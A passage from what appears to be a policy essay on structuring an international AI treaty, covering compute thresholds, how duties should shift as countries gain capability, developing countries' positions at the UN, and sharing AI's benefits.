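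An *r* of 3 to 6 seems the most reasonable basis for planning, though catch-up is likely to be faster for narrow skills. A threshold would then lose a factor of ten in one to two years. By comparison, governments took more than two and a half years to get from the Berlin Mandate to the Kyoto Protocol, and another seven to bring the protocol into force.

### Why a list of leaders might last longer

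A list of the leading countries might nonetheless stay accurate for some time. Nearly all frontier training takes place in the United States and China, and the industry that supplies it is just as concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country that wants to join the leaders must buy from these companies, which can sell it only a limited amount. Finke says that even the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes a year.

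The largest training runs are also growing, and Epoch has estimated that they use four to five times as much compute each year. A country that keeps the same number of chips for three years could, at *r* = 3, train models that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. By then the leaders' runs would use 64 to 125 times as much compute as they did at the start, and the leaders would have better algorithms too. The country would be further behind the frontier but able to build something that only the leaders can build today.

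A list therefore stays accurate longer if it records countries' rank than if it records their ability. "The two countries with the most advanced AI" could easily be the same two in 2030. "Countries that cannot train a model capable of serious harm" is the category most likely to become inaccurate, because countries leave it once they reach a fixed level of ability, and reaching that level costs less every year. In the climate convention, too, the group that contained everyone else went out of date the most. But danger depends mainly on ability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere.

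The evidence of concentration also comes from conditions in which the leading countries can spend as much as they like. An agreement that capped their training runs would slow them but not the others, unless the others had joined or could not get chips. A country whose largest training run was a tenth of the limit could close the gap by buying more chips, waiting for better algorithms, or both. Finke thinks that if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members, this could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which in treaty law can be a ground for leaving.

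## Assigning AI duties that change with capability

A cap on the leading countries' training runs would make it easier for other countries to catch up, so an AI restraint regime would need rules for when one does. Its drafters could avoid most of the mistakes of 1992. But the remedies have drawbacks, and several work much better for national income, which changes slowly, than for computing power.

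### States, data centres or training runs

Annex I assigned duties to named states, and the list became outdated. Attaching a duty to training runs avoids this, because it applies wherever a developer starts a run above a compute threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most take this approach, with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. They recommend a treaty that requires developers above a threshold to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause a project if it judged the risk unacceptable.

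A training run may last only weeks, and inspectors may not hear of it until it is over. A data centre is easier to watch because it has a fixed location and metered electricity use. If governments had to register large data centres and report who used them, inspectors could see a country's capacity growing before anyone started a dangerous run. But a Chinese company may rent an American company's chips in Malaysia, and each of the three governments can then say that another is responsible. The host government is the obvious one to hold responsible because it can cut off the power, but many host governments have no inspectors who understand AI.

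States still matter, because only states sign treaties and someone has to receive the money and technical help. It is probably best to attach limits to training runs, reporting to data centres, and help to states. The climate convention tied nearly everything to the same two lists of countries, so an argument about one duty spread to all the others.

### What to measure

Specifying a measure of capability in the agreement would stop governments from choosing whichever measure suited them, as they do in climate policy. Training compute is the usual candidate because chips are physical goods that inspectors can count, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve.

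Testing the models measures the danger more directly, but Scholefield and colleagues describe such tests as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them might still be little help to an amateur in a laboratory. Governments would be arguing about what such a result meant just as a country was about to acquire heavier duties.

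Finke describes a similar trade-off in the conditions for loosening a limit. A condition that accurately reflects the real risk is usually harder to verify, and companies with money at stake will try to meet it whether or not doing so serves its purpose. He expects governments that take the risk seriously to care most about accuracy. Verifiability seems more important for sorting countries than his ranking suggests, because a country facing heavier duties will contest any measurement open to dispute. A treaty could use compute to decide which projects to inspect, and model tests to decide what the developer must do next.

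### Triggers and vetoes

The climate convention scheduled a single review of its country lists and let any country refuse to be moved between them. An AI treaty could instead schedule regular measurements of capability and change a country's duties automatically unless governments voted to stop the change. A government that wanted a delay would then need to win votes, as Bangladesh did when it postponed its graduation from the UN's list of least developed countries.

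The measurements would have to be frequent. Under a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who studied compute thresholds in detail, think revisions may be needed every couple of months. Both proposals appear in the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

Governments would hesitate to leave these revisions to a council of experts. Finke points out that a council might weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from a government, or be more cautious. Governments might object less if the treaty already specified the consequence of passing a threshold, such as 5% of the world's AI computing power, and the experts only measured whether a country had passed it. To change the threshold itself, governments could borrow the Montreal Protocol's double majority,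 requiring separate majorities among the leading AI countries and among all the others. But only two countries lead at present, so each would have a veto.

An automatic trigger also cannot keep a great power in the agreement if it wants to leave. Finke assumes that the signatories could not physically stop each other's AI development, so a government would comply mainly to protect its reputation. This weakness matters less because the United States and China would have the heaviest duties from the first day, so the trigger would mostly apply to countries such as South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, which have more to lose by defying those two.

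### Transitions and losses

A least developed country normally gets three years to prepare for graduation, which would be far too long for AI. Finke recommends that a signatory wishing to withdraw give four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. In a study of 86 international agreements, only about 28% had shorter notice periods. The same reasoning applies to transitions, because a country that has longer to adjust than it needs to build a data centre can become a serious competitor while its duties are still light.

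However, no government can set up a competent inspectorate in four months. A treaty could start with duties that need little preparation, such as reporting large training runs and admitting foreign inspectors, and give the country a year or two to build its own oversight.

A country that joined Annex I lost both climate money and developing-country status, so it had a good reason not to join. An AI treaty could base restraint duties on compute and aid on income, so that a poor country with one very large data centre would accept inspections and still receive support. This approach is politically weak because American senators already complain that China can draw on the ozone treaty's fund, and they would object more if American money trained engineers for a rival AI industry.

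### How late a threshold can be

A hypothetical country, State B, holds 2% of the world's AI computing power, and its share grows by a factor of 1.65 each year. The treaty gives heavier duties to any country with at least 5%. To avoid reclassifying a country after one unusual year, it requires two consecutive annual readings above 5% and then gives the country a year before the heavier duties apply.

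| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State B's share of world AI compute, % | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 14.8 |
| Status | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | First reading above 5% | Second reading, grace begins | Heavier duties bind |

State B passes 5% about 22 months after the start, but its duties don't bind until year 4, when it has three times the threshold, even though nobody has cheated or obstructed the process. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year and the procedure takes *d* years from the crossing to the new duties, the country will by then have *gᵈ* times the threshold. Here *d* is between two and three years, depending on how soon the first reading follows the crossing, so at *g* = 1.65 the country will have between 2.7 and 4.5 times the threshold.

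The same procedure works well for quantities that change more slowly. A country whose income grows by 5% a year would be only 10% to 16% above the threshold when its duties changed, which is why the UN can be so patient with its least developed countries.

| Rule | When State B's heavier duties start | Its share by then |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list from year 0 | Only if governments amend the list | Unknown |
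| Consent rule | When State B agrees, perhaps never | Unknown |
| 5% threshold, two annual readings, a year's grace | Year 4 | 14.8% |
| 5% threshold, two half-yearly readings, six months' grace | Year 3 | 9.0% |
| 5% threshold, one annual reading, no grace | Year 2 | 5.4% |
| Duty on each large training run | With its first large run, possibly in year 0 | 2% or more |

Governments could also lower the trigger. To be sure the duties bound State B before it reached 5%, they would have to start the procedure at about 1.1%, which would include countries that never get near 5%. Or they could use forecasts, although a forecast is much easier to dispute than a count. In year 1, State B has 3.3%, and anyone who knows its growth rate can see that it will pass 5% within a year.

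The duty on training runs would clearly apply first. State B's 2% of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips is about 400,000 chips. If they are as powerful as H100s, State B could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a week with a tenth of them. It would therefore be subject to most of the proposed rules in year 0, long before it reached a 5% share by any measure.

This rule has a serious gap because it ignores chips that are not training a large model. State B could spend four years buying chips and using them only to serve customers. Even if the world total did not grow, State B would have 3 million chips by year 4, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold of the loosest proposed ban, in ten days. Inspectors who heard about the run after two weeks would be too late. A treaty that limits training runs therefore also needs to monitor data centres, starting while a country's share is still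 small.

### Cheating and staying below the line

Hiding chips would be easier than hiding emissions, and State B would not need to hide many. In year 2, a 10% undercount would lower its reading to 4.9%. Epoch attributes about a sixth of the world's advanced chips to small companies and unknown owners, so errors of that size are quite likely. State B could also move a fifth of its computing power to a neighbouring country just before the reading. The two-year count would then start a year later, and heavier duties would take effect only in year 5, when State B controlled 24% of the world total.

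Inspectors could count all the chips a country controls, wherever they are, and presume that any country that refuses inspections is above the threshold. This would give governments a reason to be open. It would also favor accusers, since an accused country cannot easily prove that it has no hidden chips.

A country could also stay below the threshold honestly. Suppose State B kept its share at 4.9% for four years while the world total doubled annually, leaving it with 16 times as many chips. If training also needed only a third as much compute each year, State B could train models that, at the start, would have required about 1,300 times the compute it had. It would still be below the threshold, because a share measures a country's position relative to others rather than its ability. An absolute limit on compute or duties that increased gradually would address this. If the number of inspections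 rose with the number of chips, State B would gain very little by stopping at 4.9%.

Powerful countries would try to choose the measure. China's share is much larger by location than by ownership, so a 6% threshold would include China if the treaty counted by location and exclude it if the treaty counted by owner. Both ways of counting are defensible, and all the negotiators would know in advance which one would include China. Switzerland's proposed tests for climate contributors had the same problem. Countries can agree on a measure more easily before anyone knows which of them will cross the threshold, which is a reason to set thresholds for the countries now in the middle well before any of them gets close.

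State B might also refuse to sign a treaty that could keep adding to its duties. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out, because their views of the risks and benefits of AI will probably change faster than their views on most subjects. But if State B could leave at four months' notice and had a year's grace before heavier duties applied, it could learn of those duties in year 3 and leave before they took effect. A limit on how far duties can grow without new consent seems better, much as the UN caps each member's share of its budget at 22%. State B would then know when it signed how heavy its duties could become, though the treaty might prove too weak if the risks turned out to be worse than anyone had expected.

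### When the heavier category is the prize

Countries stayed out of Annex I because staying out was the better deal. With AI, the countries that take on more duties could have the better deal. Suppose a treaty licenses a few countries to keep training frontier models under inspection, while all the others promise not to train any. The licensed countries have more duties on paper, but they also keep the most valuable technology and the companies and military advantages that come with it. Other governments would press to join them, and the licensed countries would want to keep the group small.

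The American chip export tiers of 2025 were a little like this, since governments complained about being left out of the top tier and nobody had to persuade a country to accept a higher tier.

Under Annex I, the problem was that a country could refuse to move. State B would want to move into a licensed tier, but the countries already there would use any veto they had to keep it out. State B would also have reason to exaggerate its computing power instead of hiding it. If it had 4% and the licence required 5%, it could qualify by buying about 200,000 more chips, so a treaty meant to restrain AI would reward it for adding computing power.

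The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids a race to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by setting a cutoff date, but this makes the privilege permanent, and India has never joined. India may well object to a similar arrangement for AI. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN in September 2026 that each nation has a right to develop its own models (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

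Several proposals would give the privilege of training large models to an international laboratory instead of to countries. In examples collected by Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge would let only a joint laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban anything above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10^24 for a multinational consortium. In principle this is the cleanest answer to the problem of a privileged tier, because no country could join a licensed tier or keep others out of it. But it also seems the hardest to get governments to sign, because they would still fight over where the laboratory was, who controlled it and who could use its models, and the United States would have to give up a lead it now holds alone.

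If governments do want tiers, they should at least avoid rewarding countries that have many chips with permission to train AI models. A country that passes a threshold can be required to admit inspectors without gaining a right to build something that others may not.

### What developing countries have asked for

Governments of developing countries have mostly asked for more AI and said much less about limiting it. Their main opportunity to speak so far was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as the first universal forum on the subject with a General Assembly mandate, and puts attendance at nearly 170 states. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits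 all* (2026). Most other groups, including companies and academics, put safety first.

Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China. The statement, published by the Group of 77 (2026), calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and makes four requests:

- permanent support for building capacity, including technology transfer and access to data and infrastructure
- voluntary ways of financing this support
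- a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships as well as discussion
- better coordination within the UN.

It also endorses safe and trustworthy AI with human oversight, but it does not propose any limit on development.

The coalition's statement does not mention CBDR. In it, the coalition asks for respect for "national circumstances, development priorities and policy space", which is fairly close to the wording that qualifies the principle in the Paris Agreement. On climate, the same coalition still insists on the principle by name, as in a statement by the Group of 77 on the Paris Agreement. It also insists in climate talks that developed countries are obliged to pay, but on AI it asks for voluntary finance. One possible reason is that China is among the leaders in AI, so a principle that gave heavier duties to the most capable countries would apply to it.

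The explicit demand that the Dialogue adopt CBDR came from two coalitions outside government, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, says they have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively. They want the principle to apply between developed and developing countries (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*).

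Dividing countries into developed and developing would fit AI badly. China is a developing country by the usual definition, so the second-strongest AI power would have lighter duties than Malta and Croatia. Yet the coalitions' own summary, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026), criticizes the dominance of AI by a handful of American and Chinese companies. Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) would work much better for AI if they were assigned by capability. The countries that have done most to create the risk from AI are also the most able to limit it, at least for now, whereas in climate policy past responsibility and present capability often lead to different lists of countries.

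Prominent governments do not seem to have invoked common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) for AI, though some other government may have. Jahangir and Hendrix summarise speeches at the UN in September by 11 governments outside the Western AI powers and China, and quote none that used the principle. However, 128 delegations raised AI in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

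The speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected show no common position on restraint. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice-president, speaking for its president, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, and Barbados wanted every state to help shape the rules. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa brought up the minerals they supply, which give them leverage that most poor countries lack.

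Pakistan has since repeated its warning at the Security Council. Its UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not become a way to block other countries' access, according to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*.

The Dialogue did little to bring restraint closer. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. None of them involves slowing AI down. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reported that one co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said the risks were very real but governments should not "stop the innovation".

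Developing countries are therefore not yet a bloc on this question. A treaty that gave them all the same exemption might make them one, since being grouped outside Annex I seems to have made countries more likely to side with one another on emission cuts.

### The same ban for everyone

Many of these difficulties disappear if every country has the same limit. The main treaty proposals already work this way, and the argument for uniformity is stronger for AI than it was for climate. A coal plant in an exempt country adds slightly to global warming, but if a single AI model could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic, one exempt country could cause the whole disaster. Developers would also be tempted to move their largest training runs to the countries with the lightest rules, and renting computing power abroad is much easier than relocating a steelworks.

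Countries could still differ in what they paid and what help they received. The Southern civil society coalitions come close to this position. They want CBDR in international cooperation, but Lean reports that they also want a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as autonomous weapons and remote biometric recognition. They apparently see no need to give poor countries lighter duties under that moratorium.

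However, a uniform ban can still create two tiers. The leading companies have already trained models with more than 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, the two strictest proposed limits. If a treaty forbade new training runs above those limits, these companies could keep their existing models, but nobody else could make similar ones. Such a treaty would divide countries by what they had achieved before a certain date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Pakistan would have good reason to call this gatekeeping. The leaders could address the complaint by withdrawing their existing models, which they would be very reluctant to do, or by sharing access to them.

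Sharing the benefits is therefore part of the case for a uniform ban, and governments at least accept it in principle. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, backed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Its premise is that humanity should share AI equitably, according to The National's editorial *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026). In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked for the benefits to be shared among all stakeholders.

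There are several proposals for how to do it. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, suggests a hub for technology transfer and technical help, modelled on one the UN already runs for climate technology. South Korea has proposed a Global AI Hub. The Southern coalitions want a public computing facility, with a central hub coordinating research centres open to scientists from developing countries. The UN is also considering an AI fund, though when the Dialogue opened, the president of the General Assembly thought it was too early to discuss amounts.

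The UN budget formula could determine who pays. Under the current scale, the United States would pay $220 million toward a fund of $1 billion a year, China $200 million, South Korea $23 million and Türkiye $7 million. The shares would change as economies grew, and nobody would have to decide whether China is a developing country. China and the G77 might still refuse, since they have asked for voluntary finance.

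Deciding what to share is harder than deciding who pays. A treaty could safely give poor countries cheap access to existing models for medicine, teaching and farming. But the Group of 77 wants its members to be able to develop and adapt AI, not just use it, and the Dialogue's co-chairs also noted the need for capacity and "not access alone". Developing AI requires chips, and a research centre with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit set by the strictest proposed ban in a month. A generous technology-transfer programme would therefore give inspectors more places to watch.

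A shared facility could reduce this conflict. If a central hub scheduled the work of all the research centres, its operators would know about every large training run, and researchers could still build models. Governments would have to trust the operators with their data, and a country that wants an independent AI industry might not join. But developing countries that joined would get much more than access to a foreign company's chatbot.

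Promises of help would also need to be more reliable than they were in climate policy. The climate convention lets developing countries do less if the money does not come, but an AI treaty could not sensibly let a poor country start a dangerous training run because a donor missed a payment. Donors could instead pay several years' contributions before the ban took effect. That would be expensive, but it would remove the most reasonable excuse for breaking the ban.

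### Starting with a framework

Governments that cannot agree on limits could begin with a framework convention, as they did for climate. The first treaty sets general duties and institutions, and later protocols add the details. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that this may be the most practical form for an AI treaty, partly because proposals for separate treaties have paid little attention to how each would be designed and developed. They concede that many framework conventions have achieved little, so they propose a hybrid with a wide scope but specific, enforceable duties on the subjects where states already agree.

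The climate convention shows that a framework can do harm even when its duties are soft. Governments had little reason to fight long over the Annex I country list in 1992, but once Kyoto's binding targets depended on it, joining would have placed a heavy burden on the countries outside it. For AI, it would be safest to keep country categories out of the framework altogether and define them separately in each protocol, with an expiry date for each definition. Governments would then have to argue about categories more often, but only about one duty at a time.

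Speed is a bigger worry. If AI negotiations moved as slowly as the climate talks, a threshold would be useless long before the protocol came into force. The framework would therefore need a way to make binding changes without ratification, as the Montreal Protocol has. Governments are reluctant to give up this control, and they have usually done so only for duties they already understood.

The hybrid also depends on states agreeing on something specific, and so far they agree mostly on access and capacity. EJIL: Talk! found that governments' statements at the Dialogue contained very little on where to deal with risks to peace and security. A framework written today would therefore probably contain firm duties to help poorer countries and vague ones to limit danger. It could still include a duty to register large data centres and report serious incidents. The United States and China are already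 discussing an incident channel, and registration would place almost no burden on countries with few data centres. The climate convention's duty to compile emissions inventories was similarly modest, and every later agreement relied on the figures. An AI register would give negotiators of a later protocol several years of data, including data on a country at 2% that nobody was yet worried about.
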